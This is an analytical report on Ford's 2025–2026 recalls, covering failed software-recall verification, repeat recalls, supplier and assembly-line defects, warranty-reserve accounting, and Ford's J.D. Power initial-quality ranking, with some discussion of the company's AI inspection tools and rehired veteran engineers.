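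Kelley Blue Book attributes the audit to the consent order. The timing fits, because the matter reached Ford's safety reviewers 12 days after the order. But Ford deserves some credit because the auditors went back to 2017, further than the three years the order required.

The installation tool is the clearest example in these recalls of Ford trusting an automated result that was wrong. Ford accepted the tool's report of success without reliably confirming which software the module was running afterwards. An experienced engineer might well have insisted on that check when Ford designed the process. There is no sign that the tool used AI.

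Since 15 January 2025, Ford has required dealers to obtain an approval code for new software recalls and a first group of older ones. They get the code by verifying the software, a stronger automated check than the one it replaced. In instructions for a later recall, Ford (2025) told technicians to enter the campaign number in an online form, where the status "Complete" means that the vehicle has the new software. The form also recognises over-the-air updates.

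### The second recalls of June 2026

The audit began with repairs made using FDRS. In March 2025 the auditors realised that IDS might have the same weakness and that much of its historical data was missing. In November Ford approved another programme to assess the older repairs made using IDS. In April 2026 its reviewers decided that dealers might have closed several recalls without installing the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V369* (2026).

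Hughes counted seven repeat recalls in June, covering more than 387,000 vehicles. AutoInformed (2026) lists two more from the same batch, for the 2014 F-150 and the 2019 Lincoln Nautilus. With those two recalls and newer counts for some of the other seven, the total is nearly 438,000 vehicles.

| Fault that may remain | US vehicles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling after damage to the fuel tank (2012–2018 Focus) | 257,868 | NHTSA |
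| Daytime running lamps that fail to dim | 91,198 | AutoInformed |
| Sudden downshift into first gear (2014 F-150) | 44,963 | AutoInformed |
| Windows that close with too much force (2017 Escape) | 18,124 | AutoInformed |
| Brief selection of the wrong gear (2018 F-150) | 10,742 | NHTSA |
| Clutch breakage and possible fire (Focus and Fusion) | 5,252 | AutoInformed |
| Loss of the instrument display in the cold (2017 F-150) | 4,445 | NHTSA |
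| Instrument software (2019 Mustang, Nautilus and Navigator) | 4,148 | Ford |
| Weak detection of hands off the wheel (2019 Nautilus) | 1,013 | AutoInformed |

The Focus accounts for more than half of these vehicles. A valve in its fuel-vapour system can stick open, and the resulting vacuum can deform the plastic fuel tank and stall the engine. The repair included software to detect the stuck valve. Ford recalled 1,282,596 of these cars in 2018, and the repeat recall covers one in five of them.

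The share of repairs that failed may have been lower than one in five, because Ford included both cars that it knew had the wrong software and cars whose software it could not confirm because of gaps in the records. It told NHTSA that 100 percent had the defect, in effect counting every missing record as a failed repair. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the figure can't be used to measure how well dealers did the work. Ford also had to enlarge the recall in July because a filter in its search had left out cars in some US territories.

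Ford had an early warning about this repair. In 2019 it recalled 57,488 of the same cars again because their engine computers "did not have" the intended update, according to VehicleFlaws' *Recall 19V515000*. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into the 2018 recall, citing 98 incidents but no crashes. A wider audit in 2019 might have caught many of the other failed repairs years sooner.

Failed repairs also distort the official completion rates. By April 2026 Ford had counted 378,779 of 391,836 vehicles, or 97 percent, as remedied in its 2022 recall for trailer brakes, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 22V193* (2026). The published total rose from year to year even though Ford had meanwhile recalled 10,627 of those vehicles again. Some of the F-150s and Mavericks in those two recalls are probably also in the trailer-module recall.

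### Testing software before release

Verification ensures that a vehicle has the intended software, but that software can still contain errors. Ford says it now tests code in hundreds of thousands of automated scenarios, designed to imitate unpredictable real-world use, before it reaches a vehicle. It credits this work with finding errors earlier. Noble reported in *Ford had a record-breaking recall year* that Ford has also split its quality teams between hardware and software and uses AI and machine learning to detect problems sooner.

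Galhotra told Noble that software needs so many tests because drivers do things at different speeds and in different orders. One driver may get in 100 milliseconds after opening the door and another after 500, and one may turn on the radio before fastening the seat belt. Ford needs tools that can simulate such a sequence "millions and millions of times", he said, to find the one case that causes trouble.

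The 2018 F-150 recall in the June batch illustrates his point. If the driver moves the lever from Park to Drive in about 30 milliseconds, the truck can engage Reverse for up to a second. A tester moving the lever at an ordinary speed might never see this.

The number of scenarios is still a weak measure of how thorough the tests are. Ten actions can occur in more than 3.6 million orders, even ignoring differences in timing, so hundreds of thousands of scenarios cover only a small part of what drivers might do. Engineers have to choose the cases most likely to cause trouble, and long experience of past failures should help them choose.

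The trailer fault would have been hard to find by hand. If it appeared once in every 10,000 starts (Ford has not published a rate), a truck that workers started five times in the plant would have one chance in 2,000 of showing it. Testers would need about 30,000 starts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, which is tedious for a person but easy for an automated test rig. The rig would need a real module or a very close imitation of its timing, because a rough simulation could miss the race condition.

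At that assumed rate, about 30 trucks a month would have shown the warning across Ford's plants. A worker who restarted the truck and saw the message disappear could reasonably have taken it for a passing glitch. Software that searched the fault records of all the trucks would have been more likely to detect the pattern.

Ford's executives complained about automated quality systems, but they present automation as part of the solution to software faults. The argument is convincing, because a module with faulty code looks the same as a good one, and neither a person nor a camera can find the fault by physical inspection. Even an electronic check of the software version would have missed the fault in the trailer modules, because they were running the version Ford had approved.

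Veteran engineers could still have helped at the design review. Even without knowing about the race condition, a reviewer could have asked what the module would do if it failed to join the network, and required that it restart itself in that case. That safeguard might have made the error harmless.

Ford has not said when it introduced the automated scenarios, or whether it runs them on suppliers' software and on code already in production. The trailer module stayed in production with the error until February 2026, so either the tests did not cover the module or they failed to reproduce the fault.

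## Recalls of vehicles built in 2025 and 2026

By January 2025, Ford had been hiring veteran engineers for about a year and a half, and about 20 of its plants already had phones that used AI for inspections. Recalls of vehicles built since then are therefore a fairer test of its reforms than the injector or rear-view camera recalls, although these vehicles still contain many older parts and older code.

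### The driver's seat that reclined by itself

The July 2026 seat recall is the most relevant to the reforms, because Ford adopted the new recline motor for the Explorer and Aviator more than two years after it began hiring veteran quality engineers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V470* (2026) lists two component makers, Shenghuabo Group of Shanghai and a Lear factory in Mexico, but does not state which made the motor.

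Many Ford models have the same seat memory function, but only this pairing of motor and control strategy caused the defect. Ford estimated that 100 percent of the 79,579 vehicles had it. A prototype with the new motor would have had it too, so testers could have found it in any such prototype by using the memory function often enough.

By 26 June Ford had 133 reports, or about one for every 64,000 days of the vehicles' combined age. If the seat actually reclined 20 times for every report, and one test at the end of the line is as likely to trigger the fault as a day of ordinary use, then testing the 370 or so vehicles that Ford built each day would have produced a failure roughly every nine days. At that rate, Ford could have found the problem within weeks if somebody had taken the first failures seriously.

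By 4 June 2026 Ford had drafted a message to dealers about the seats, which suggests that some staff regarded them as a service problem. Ford's safety reviewers took up the case that day. A week later they learned that the memory function cannot start above 3 mph and that the motor stalls when it meets an obstacle. They could have closed the case on those grounds, much as they had closed the trailer-module case seven months earlier, but they inspected an affected vehicle on 17 June and found that the seatback could reach the second row and trap a passenger. Ford approved a recall on 7 July.

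Ford knew of no injuries and no complaints to NHTSA, so it appears to have acted without the agency's prompting. That is an improvement on the big camera recalls of 2025.

Ford stopped using the motor in production on 27 June. Assuming an average production rate, it had built about 8,500 of the recalled vehicles since the reviewers first met. The quick switch suggests that Ford could still get another suitable motor, but as of 21 July it had no remedy for the vehicles already built.

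(The recall report carries that date, ten working days after the approval, although the law allows five from the decision that a defect affects safety. Ford may have made that decision after 7 July, or the date may belong to a revised version. The report does not explain the gap.)

Ford has not said whether its weekly design reviews considered the new motor. The reviewers may never have seen it, because a change of supplier can look like a purchasing matter if the replacement meets the old specification.

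### Two faults that began at suppliers

In December 2025 Ford recalled 679 trucks and SUVs because the electronic brake booster, which multiplies the force of the driver's foot on the pedal, could switch off while the vehicle was moving. The driver then has to press harder and needs more distance to stop, although the electric parking brake adds some braking at the rear wheels. The boost stays off until the vehicle has been parked and the booster module has entered sleep mode.

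According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V823* (2025), the problem was in a chip inside the booster's pump motor. Resistors that should match differed slightly because of manufacturing variation. The mismatch was within the specified limits, but it could cause the module to wrongly detect a failure under some operating conditions. Ford had not seen this in development or validation tests.

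As with the cracked injectors, a part could meet its specification and still fail, so checking more parts against the same limits would not have helped. Engineers would have had a better chance of finding the problem when they set the limits, if someone had asked how the module would behave with the worst mismatch those limits allowed.

The supplier, Bosch, found the fault in a part returned under warranty from a 2025 F-150 and told Ford on 25 September 2025. Ford stopped shipments from the affected plants on 30 October. By mid-November it knew of three warranty claims and no accidents.

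Bosch may have been watching returned boosters closely because Ford had recalled 2025 vehicles in July over a loss of boost with the same warning signs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V488* names Bosch as the maker in that recall too. The recall covered over 312,000 vehicles, according to *More than 312,000 Ford and Lincoln Vehicles Recalled For Braking Problems*.

Ford also recalled Mavericks in December 2025 because part of the panel on top of the dashboard can come off and hit somebody when the passenger airbag inflates. The airbag pushes out through a pair of doors welded to the underside of the panel, and the weld may be too weak. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V884* (2025) attributes the weak welds to a combination of conditions at the supplier's factory in Hermosillo, Mexico. Hot weather had warmed the parts, power fluctuations had weakened the welding machine's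 clamp or vibration, and a mat under the panel was out of place.

Ford discovered the defect on 15 October, when a panel came loose in one of its own airbag tests. No customer had reported it. Ford estimated that 1 percent of the 6,897 vehicles had the defect, or about 69 trucks. At that rate, a test of one Maverick picked at random from the group would have had only a 1 in 100 chance of revealing the defect, so either Ford was lucky, it tests a great many airbags, or the true share is well above 1 percent.

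An inspector on Ford's assembly line would have been unlikely to spot the problem, since a weak weld can look much like a strong one. The supplier had a better chance, because the welding machine produced the fault and calibration data that investigators later used. An alarm on clamp force might have stopped some of the bad panels on the day they were made.

The repair is slow. Ford's *Safety Recall 25SE7* (2026), a bulletin to dealers, covers 6,881 trucks and allows about eight hours of labour for each, or about 55,000 hours in total. Owners of trucks with the six-speaker audio system had to wait for parts that Ford expected on 15 June 2026, eight months after the failed test.

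### Faults on the assembly line

On 18 October 2025, a station that applies windshield adhesive at Ford's Chicago plant signaled a major fault, and the line stopped. The five-minute water-leak test that the plant runs on every vehicle then revealed gaps in the adhesive on an Explorer. Staff found more gaps by walking the line and cutting out windshields. They repaired one of the station's pumps, but gaps appeared again on the next two days, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V024* (2026).

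The resulting recall covers eight Explorers, all of which Ford built on 19 and 20 October, after it knew of the problem. The automatic alarm and the water test had both worked, but the plant relied too soon on a repair that had not fixed the fault.

The report does not explain how the eight vehicles passed the water test. A gap in the adhesive may weaken the bond without letting water in. The federal standard concerns the bond's strength, requiring at least half of the windshield's edge on each side to stay attached in a crash test. A camera could directly detect such a gap before the glass goes on, but Ford has not disclosed whether the Chicago station had a camera or what kind of sensor raised the alarm.

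At the same plant that autumn and winter, an electronic tool that tightens joints in the instrument panel was sometimes out of use, so workers used manual tools instead. Some joints ended up loose, including one that grounds the heater fan motor, so the defroster could fail. Plant staff raised the problem in January 2026 after a review of warranty claims, and Ford recalled 55 Explorers and Aviators, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V202* (2026). Quality suffered here because an automated system was out of use, whereas the executives had complained about relying on such systems too much.

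### The Navigator's passenger seat

In October 2026 Ford recalled 36,994 Lincoln Navigators because the front passenger seat can slide or recline without anyone touching the controls. The fault is in "chauffeur mode", which lets a second-row passenger move the front seat from a touchscreen to gain legroom. Daily Voice reported that residue on the screen can set the seat moving, and that pressing certain buttons together can keep it moving. Potter, in *Nearly 37,000 Lincoln Navigators Recalled Over Phantom Passenger Seat Movement*, describes a communication error in which the module behind the rear controls sends another module a command it should not receive. The two accounts are consistent if the software registered the residue as a touch and passed the command on.

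Ford began investigating in August 2026, after a customer reported that the seat had reclined against their legs. It had three warranty claims and one field report, and knew of no injuries. Its remedy is a software update that removes chauffeur mode.

The build dates run from November 2023 to August 2026. Ford must have designed the feature before most of the veterans arrived, so the recall is little evidence of how well their design reviews work. But Ford's software tests had not caught the error, even though the vehicle was still in production in 2026. Dirty fingers or an unusual pair of button presses can trigger it, and both are common enough in a family car.

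The Navigator had another seat recall in 2026. The driver's seat automatically backs away when it meets an obstacle. On some vehicles, it could back into the end of its track, detect that as a second obstacle and reverse again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V120* dates the safety review to January 2026, and Ford's *Safety Recall 26S11* limits the recall to 1,189 vehicles built over three weeks. The three seat recalls in a year had different causes: a motor, a touchscreen feature and a configuration error.

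### What a check on the line could have found

| Recall | US vehicles | Cause | How it came to light | Could a check on the line have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer and Aviator driver's seat | 79,579 | Design: new motor with unsuitable controls | Reports of seats reclining | Not with a camera; perhaps by testing the memory function |
| Brake booster | 679 | Supplier part: chip variation within limits | Warranty return examined by Bosch | Very unlikely |
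| Maverick instrument panel | 6,897 | Supplier part: weak weld | Ford's own airbag test | Very unlikely |
| Explorer windshield | 8 | Assembly: failed adhesive equipment | Station alarm and water test | Yes, and checks did find it in other vehicles |
| Navigator passenger seat | 36,994 | Software | Customer report | Not with a camera; perhaps with unusual touchscreen tests |

Design is the better label for the seat motor defect because the motor failed only with one control strategy, and Ford was responsible for making the two work together. The defect could also go under supplier parts, since the motor misread the seat's position.

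Cameras could plausibly have detected only one of the five faults, the windshield, which accounts for eight of about 124,000 vehicles, so better cameras would have made almost no difference to this group. The two seat recalls make up 94 percent of the vehicles, and better design reviews and more imaginative testing might have prevented them.

Two smaller cases from 2025 are closer to what Ford's inspection phones are supposed to catch. In April, staff inspecting a Maverick before delivery at the Hermosillo plant noticed that the lamp showing whether the passenger airbag is off had come loose inside the dashboard. They then found the same fault in other trucks, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V350*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V730* describes how a warranty claim in June drew attention to air bubbles in the plastic layer of an Explorer's windshield.

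A camera would probably have shown that the lamp was out of place, and might have shown the bubbles in the windshield if they had formed by then. But Ford has not said that it had a camera on either part, so there is no record of an AI system missing either fault.

### Tracing a fault to a few days' production

A manufacturer can limit a recall to eight vehicles only if it knows which vehicles went through a particular station on a particular day. Ford's records were detailed enough for this in several of these cases. For the loose joints, it could identify the 55 vehicles that workers had assembled without the electronic tool over 12 weeks.

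Ford could match each suspect brake booster to the vehicle that received it, so it recalled only 679 vehicles out of a year's production of five models. The July booster recall, which covered the same five models, was about 460 times as large. Without records linking boosters to vehicles, Ford might have had to replace boosters in hundreds of thousands of vehicles to reach the few with a bad chip. Ford's *Safety Recall 25SD4* (2026) allows dealers about two hours for each replacement.

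Ford traced Maverick panels made between 7 and 20 August 2025 to trucks built as late as 5 September. Parts can wait in stock before workers fit them. Ford appears to have identified the affected vehicles more accurately than in its 2020 camera recall, when it got the last build date of the Explorers wrong.

Tracing can limit the damage only after someone has found the fault. Ford built trucks with suspect boosters for over ten months before Bosch told it about the problem. A narrow recall also depends on a correct diagnosis. Heat and power fluctuations in Hermosillo may not have been limited to two weeks in August, and the Maverick report does not explain why the risk ended on August 20. If Ford set the date range too narrowly, some owners with weak panels have not received a recall letter.

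### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

Ford's recall reports are a poor guide to the number of faulty vehicles, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Ford estimated that 1 percent of the eight Explorers had the windshield defect, which is less than a tenth of a vehicle. But *Compliance Recall 26C02* (2026), the bulletin Ford sent to dealers, says that all eight have gaps in the adhesive. Ford also estimated that 5 percent of the 55 vehicles recalled for loose joints, or about three, had the defect, although it already had four warranty reports. Ford seems to enter a low round number when it does not know the true share.

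The driver's seat recall would also dominate any total of defective vehicles. Ford estimates that it involves 79,579 defective vehicles, while the booster, Maverick and windshield recalls together involve fewer than 100. Ford's apparent quality in this period would therefore depend almost entirely on whether the total included every vehicle with the recalled seat motor or only those whose seats had moved.

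The list of five recalls is also incomplete. If production was steady, the trailer-module recall includes about 800,000 vehicles built since the start of 2025, more than six times as many as these five combined. More recalls will follow as the vehicles age. The Navigator's seat fault took 33 months to reach Ford's investigators, and an Explorer built in June 2026 had been on the road for less than six months by early December.

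Ford also recalls vehicles more readily now. It recalled the eight Explorers without any warranty claims, and nearly 7,000 Mavericks after one failed test. Even a complete count for 2025 and 2026 would therefore not be directly comparable with a count for vehicles of the same age five years earlier.

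## What the defects cost Ford in warranty and recall spending

Ford does not publish the cost of most recalls, but its accounts combine recall and ordinary warranty costs in one total. In 2025 Ford paid $5.7 billion for this work and set aside $9.0 billion for present and future repairs, almost exactly as much as it had set aside in 2024. Its executives nevertheless told investors that warranty costs were falling, and they were largely right. Costs seem to have peaked in late 2024, and the yearly totals do not show the decline that followed.

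### How Ford accounts for a repair

When Ford sells a vehicle, it estimates what warranty repairs and recalls will cost and immediately records the full amount as an expense, called the warranty accrual. This amount is added to a reserve, which is a liability in Ford's accounts, not cash set aside. When a dealer later repairs the vehicle, Ford pays the dealer and reduces the reserve, so the repair does not lower profit a second time.

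Ford's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) distinguishes ordinary warranty repairs from field service actions, which are safety recalls, emission recalls and other product campaigns. According to *Commitments and Contingencies*, Ford estimates warranty repairs from the frequency and average cost of past claims for each vehicle line and model year. For field service actions, it also considers how severe past problems were.

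Estimates based on history are slow to reflect a change in quality. If Ford builds a better Explorer, its estimate for the first ones will be too high because it still reflects worse Explorers. For the same reason, its estimate for a model with a new defect will be too low. Ford reviews its estimates regularly, so both errors should shrink as claims come in.

Ford corrects a wrong warranty estimate in the period when it discovers the error. Suppose it sold 100,000 trucks in 2022 and set aside $1,000 for each, then found a defect in 2025 that will cost another $300 per truck. Ford records the extra $30 million as an expense in 2025, although the mistake dates from 2022 or earlier. High warranty expenses in one year are therefore often the result of defects in vehicles built several years before.

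Ford's published figures are net of the amounts it expects to recover from suppliers. But Ford records a recovery only when it has agreed the details with the supplier and is virtually certain of the money, so it may record the cost of a supplier's mistake in one year and the supplier's payment in another. Warranty costs can also fall because suppliers are paying a larger share, even if the number of defects hasn't fallen.

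The figures don't include the $165 million civil penalty or any sales that Ford lost because defects hurt its reputation.

### Why the reserve grew by half in two years

| $ millions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve at the start of the year | 11,504 | 14,032 |
| Payments for repairs | −5,831 | −5,733 |
| New accruals for vehicles sold that year | +6,294 | +6,707 |
| Increases for vehicles sold earlier | +2,690 | +2,266 |
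| Currency and other changes | −625 | −82 |
| **Reserve at the end of the year** | **14,032** | **17,190** |
| Both kinds of accrual added together | 8,984 | 8,973 |

The sum of the two accruals is the best measure of a year's cost, because it includes repairs that Ford expects but has not yet paid for. It fell by only $11 million in 2025, as Ford set aside $413 million more for vehicles sold that year and $424 million less for vehicles sold earlier.

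The reserve still grew by nearly $3.2 billion in 2025 because Ford set aside far more than it paid out. At the end of 2023 the reserve would have covered about two years of payments at the 2024 rate, and by the end of 2025 it covered three years.

Some of that money is for repairs that Ford had promised but not yet made. For example, Ford did not plan to write to owners about the final injector repair until late July 2026, so most of the money for that recall was probably still in the reserve at the end of 2025. Ford may also have become more cautious in its estimates. If it has set aside too much, it can later reduce the reserve and report a higher profit even if its vehicles have not improved.

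The increases for vehicles sold in earlier years came to almost $5 billion over the two years, money Ford had not expected to need when it sold them. These increases have grown by 26 percent a year since 2022, according to OpenCapital's *Product Warranty Accrual Preexisting Increase Decrease*, which implies a 2022 figure of about $1.1 billion. They do not all concern old models, since a truck sold in December 2024 counts as an earlier sale in the 2025 accounts.

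Ford's warranty accruals for new vehicles in 2025 averaged about $1,500 per vehicle across the 4.4 million it sold to dealers and other buyers worldwide. The true average is probably higher, because the 4.4 million includes vehicles that partner companies built and sold in China and Turkey. New accruals rose 13.1 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, according to OpenCapital's *Product Warranty Accrual Warranties Issued*.

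### The "one time" jump of 2024

In July 2024 Ford reported warranty and recall costs of $2.3 billion for the second quarter. That was $800 million more than in the first quarter and $700 million more than a year earlier, according to Edmunds' *Ford Is Losing Billions a Year Due to Recalls and Warranty Work*. Adjusted earnings were 47 cents a share, while analysts had expected 68 cents.

ABC News' *Ford 2Q net income falls 4.7% as pretax profits drop* (2024) reported that John Lawler, then chief financial officer, attributed the costs to vehicles from the 2021 model year and earlier. The investment bank Piper Sandler named the 2016 and 2021 model years in particular, according to Ford Authority (2024). Ford lowered its yearly profit forecast for Ford Blue, its combustion and hybrid business, from $6.5 billion to $6 billion. It still expected to meet its warranty cost target for 2024.

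Most of the $2.3 billion that Edmunds wrote Ford had "spent" had probably not left the company yet. The figure is much closer to Ford's average quarterly accruals in 2024, which were $2.2 billion, than to its average quarterly payments, which were just under $1.5 billion.

Lawler called the increase a "one time" jump, Quartz reported, but the full-year accounts make that hard to accept. If the $2.3 billion covers the same costs as the two accruals in the table, Ford set aside about $3.8 billion in the first half of 2024. That leaves $5.2 billion for the second half, an average of $2.6 billion a quarter, which is more than in the quarter Lawler presented as an exception.

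### Falling costs in 2025

Ford's warranty costs in the third quarter of 2025 were $450 million lower than a year earlier, according to a Chinese-language summary of its October earnings call in Statementdog's *福特汽車 (F) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). The quarterly accruals make this plausible.

| $ millions, rounded | New accruals | Changes for vehicles sold earlier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2025 | 1,690 | +360 | 2,050 |
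| Second quarter 2025 | 1,660 | +1,230 | 2,890 |
| Third quarter 2025 | 1,780 | +100 | 1,880 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 1,570 | +580 | 2,150 |
| First quarter 2026 | 1,370 | −190 | 1,180 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 1,570 | +660 | 2,230 |

(OpenCapital gives the first-quarter figures, and Ford gives totals for each half-year and for 2025. The other quarters follow by subtraction and from the percentage changes that OpenCapital reports.)

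Ford's total of $1.9 billion for the third quarter of 2025 was $450 million lower than a year earlier, which implies about $2.3 billion for the third quarter of 2024. The improvement was real, but that earlier quarter was as expensive as the one with the "one time" jump. Corrections for vehicles sold earlier were also unusually low in the third quarter of 2025, and they rose again by the end of the year. A single quarter's total depends heavily on when Ford decides on a big recall or revises an estimate.

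Ford's accruals are steadier when measured by half-year. They rose from about $3.8 billion in the first half of 2024 to $5.2 billion in the second, then fell to $4.9 billion and $4.0 billion in the two halves of 2025. The yearly total stayed flat because accruals were about $1.1 billion higher than a year earlier in the first half of 2025 and about $1.1 billion lower in the second.

In February 2026 Farley told investors that Ford had "lowered material and warranty costs" in 2025, according to MarketBeat (2026). The $9 billion total fell by only $11 million, which hardly supports the remark. The remark fits adjusted operating profit better, which excludes the injector charge and other special items.

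Ford had built the vehicles in the injector recall by early 2024, so the $571 million charge almost certainly belongs with the increases for vehicles sold earlier. Without it, Ford's accruals for 2025 come to $8.4 billion, which is $582 million, or 6.5 percent, below the 2024 total. (This assumes that Ford did not treat a recall as a special item in 2024 as well.)

Ford's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the second quarter of 2026, says special items include those Ford does not generally consider "indicative of earnings from ongoing operating activities". Ford issued 153 recalls in 2025, and repairing defective vehicles is plainly part of its ongoing activities. Showing a very large recall separately still has some merit, because such a recall can hide the trend in everything else. Including the injector charge would have reduced Ford's adjusted operating profit for the second quarter of 2025 from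 $2.14 billion to $1.57 billion.

Ford also adjusts its cost comparisons for changes in the number and mix of vehicles it sells. If it sells more large trucks, which may cost more to repair, it can report lower warranty costs for comparable vehicles while the total rises. That may explain part of the rise in new accruals in 2025.

In October 2025 Ford said it was on track to cut its costs by a net $1 billion that year, excluding tariffs. According to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, it credited cheaper materials, more efficient handling of freight and duties, and lower warranty costs, but the published remarks do not break down the saving.

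### The first half of 2026

Ford set aside $3.4 billion for repairs in the first six months of 2026, down from $4.9 billion a year earlier. Without the injector recall, the amount fell by about $950 million, or 22 percent. Ford listed no recalls among its special items for 2026, so the drop did not come from moving recall costs out of adjusted profit.

These figures support Farley's claim on 25 June 2026 that lower warranty and recall costs were helping to save Ford "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". In the first quarter, the latest period covered by Ford's accounts at that time, accruals were nearly $870 million lower than a year earlier. Farley did not say which period he meant.

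More than 60 percent of that first-quarter improvement came from vehicles Ford had already sold. Ford added $356 million to its reserve for such vehicles in the first quarter of 2025 and took $189 million out a year later, evidently because it now expected cheaper or fewer repairs, or more money from suppliers. This is good news for shareholders, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the vehicles Ford was building in 2026.

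The second quarter was much less encouraging. Apart from the injector recall, Ford set aside only about $90 million less than a year earlier, even though it sold 12 percent fewer vehicles. Corrections for vehicles sold earlier were about $660 million in both years. New accruals per vehicle rose from roughly $1,400 to $1,510.

The mix of vehicles may account for some of that rise, because Ford had stopped making the Escape in North America and was selling more Expeditions, Explorers and Broncos. Ford does not list lower warranty costs among the main reasons for the quarter's results in any of its three vehicle businesses, and it reports higher warranty expenses in the electric-vehicle business. Neither this quarter nor the very good one before it is enough to establish a trend.

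Payments for repairs rose by 8 percent in the first half, to $3.0 billion. They depend on defects from earlier years and on when replacement parts become available, so they could rise further as dealers begin fitting the new injectors. The reserve grew by $381 million in the six months to the end of June, reaching $17.6 billion. It had grown by $2.2 billion in the first half of 2025.

Ford considers it reasonably possible that its larger recalls and customer satisfaction programmes will cost more than it has set aside. It estimated this extra cost at up to $1.7 billion at the end of 2025 and up to $2.0 billion six months later. If Ford had to pay all of it, the amount would exceed the saving from the first half of 2026.

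After Ford published its third-quarter results in October, Whiston (2026), an analyst at the investment research company Morningstar, wrote in *Ford Earnings* that the company was "doing a good job" on the material and warranty costs it can control, but gave no warranty figure. Ford's adjusted operating profit rose by only 2.8 percent in the quarter, and the company expected higher commodity prices to cost it about $2.5 billion over the year. Warranty savings of a few hundred million dollars are therefore hard to see in its profits.

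Ford told investors in October 2025 that recalls peak in a vehicle's third to fifth years, so it expected "meaningful improvement soon". A truck built in late 2023, a few months after Ford began hiring the veteran engineers, will be in that period from late 2025 to late 2028. Most of the vehicles those engineers could have influenced have not reached their third year yet, so lower costs in 2026 are an early sign of improvement at best. The December recall for cracked catalytic converters came too late to affect the results Ford had already published.

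### The $1 billion and $4.8 billion figures

Ford paid $3 billion for repairs in the first half of 2026 alone, so two figures that often appear in coverage of its quality problems cannot be right. CBT News, reporting on the June press call, wrote that Ford "expects $1 billion in warranty and materials costs this year". Politis' *Ford Brings Back Veteran Human Engineers After AI Quality Systems Underdeliver* similarly reported that Ford expected more than $1 billion in recall and warranty expenses.

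The $1 billion is a target for savings. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers*, which carries Bloomberg's text, reports that Ford was "aiming to cut $1 billion in costs this year", and CarExpert also describes cost reductions. The figure matches the further $1 billion improvement that, according to Statementdog, Ford forecast for 2026 on its October 2025 earnings call. At some point the reduction was mistaken for a total, which makes Ford's yearly bill look about a ninth of its real size. Because the target covers costs in general, it would be wrong to treat the whole $1 billion as a warranty saving.

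The other figure comes from a Bloomberg article that the National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA) passed on to its members. The article said Ford's recalls had "ballooned into a $4.8 billion a year problem" but did not explain what the number measures. The figure does not match anything in Ford's accounts for 2024 or 2025. Payments were $5.8 billion in 2024 and $5.7 billion in 2025, new accruals were higher still, and the two accruals together came to $9.0 billion each year.

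The article seems to date from the spring of 2024, so the $4.8 billion figure would come from 2023 or earlier. It could be what Ford paid for repairs in one of those years. According to OpenCapital's *Standard and Extended Product Warranty Accrual, Decrease for Payments*, payments were about $4.0 billion in 2021 and grew by 9.7 percent a year through 2025, so they would have passed $4.8 billion before reaching the 2024 figure. But the number could also refer to new accruals, which rose from about $4.1 billion to $6.3 billion over the same years.

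On either reading, the $4.8 billion would include ordinary warranty repairs as well as recalls, so it can't be treated as the cost of recalls alone without better evidence. It is also too old to use as Ford's current bill. It is unrelated to the $4.8 billion operating loss that Fortune (2026) reported for Ford's electric-vehicle business in 2025.

In the same article, Farley said Ford would hold newly redesigned models up to six weeks for extra checks and accept "lumpy" earnings as a result. Ford hoped this would eventually shrink its warranty reserve, which had more than doubled in five years. By June 2026 the reserve was 53 percent larger than at the end of 2023.

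### What the engineers saved and what AI cost

No published source separates the savings due to the veteran engineers from Ford's other savings, or estimates the losses due to AI. SupplyChainBrain introduces Farley's comments on warranty costs with a remark that the engineers' work "is flowing directly to Ford's bottom line." But Bloomberg made that link, and Farley's quoted words do not mention the engineers. Several later reports linked the engineers' work to his comments in the same way.

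Ford's published accounts do not show how much, if any, of its repair spending went on bad designs that an AI tool let through. They combine repairs for every kind of defect, whether it began with a designer, a supplier or a programmer, and do not record whether a person or an AI tool had checked the part.

The engineers would need to prevent only a small share of Ford's repair costs to be worth their pay. Ford has not published what they cost, but if each of the 350 costs $250,000 a year including benefits, together they cost about $88 million a year, or 1 percent of what Ford set aside for repairs in 2025. Preventing one recall as expensive as the injector recall would cover that for more than six years. The hiring therefore looks sensible, although this estimate doesn't show that it has already saved Ford more than it cost.

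Ford could partly measure the effect, because it tracks claims by vehicle line and model year. It could publish the average repair cost in the first two years for models from before and after the weekly design reviews began. Comparing parts that the veterans reviewed with parts they didn't would be even better. The results would still need careful interpretation, because Ford changed other things at the same time. For example, its new engine and transmission tests last up to seven times as long as the old ones and include extreme conditions, to expose faults that used to appear only after years on the road.

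## Ford's first place in the 2026 J.D. Power survey

In J.D. Power's 2026 Initial Quality Study, Ford owners reported 152 problems per 100 vehicles (PP100), the fewest for any mainstream brand. The study measures owners' first complaints, which arrive within months, while most of the repair bills for a vehicle built in 2026 are still years away.

### How J.D. Power counts problems

Between June 2025 and May 2026, J.D. Power surveyed 78,514 people who had bought or leased a new 2026 model, each after 90 days of ownership. It asked 227 questions about everything from the seats to the powertrain (the engine, transmission and related parts), according to J.D. Power (2026). Since 2024, the study has also included repair visits reported by dealers. One of its ten categories covers problems found only in those repair records, which suggests that J.D. Power tries not to count the same fault twice.

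The score is the number of problems divided by the number of vehicles, times 100. If 1,000 owners report 1,520 problems, the brand scores 152 PP100, or about 1.5 problems per vehicle.

Owners report defects and also design problems, including menus that work as intended but are hard to use. The Autopian's *Ford Just Beat Lexus In Initial Quality* (2026) points out that every problem counts equally, so an annoying menu adds as much to the score as a complete engine failure. Infotainment, which includes the touchscreen and phone connections, accounts for 44.4 of the 177 problems per 100 mainstream vehicles, or a quarter. Better cupholders contributed more than any other item to the industry's improvement in 2026.

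### From tenth place to first

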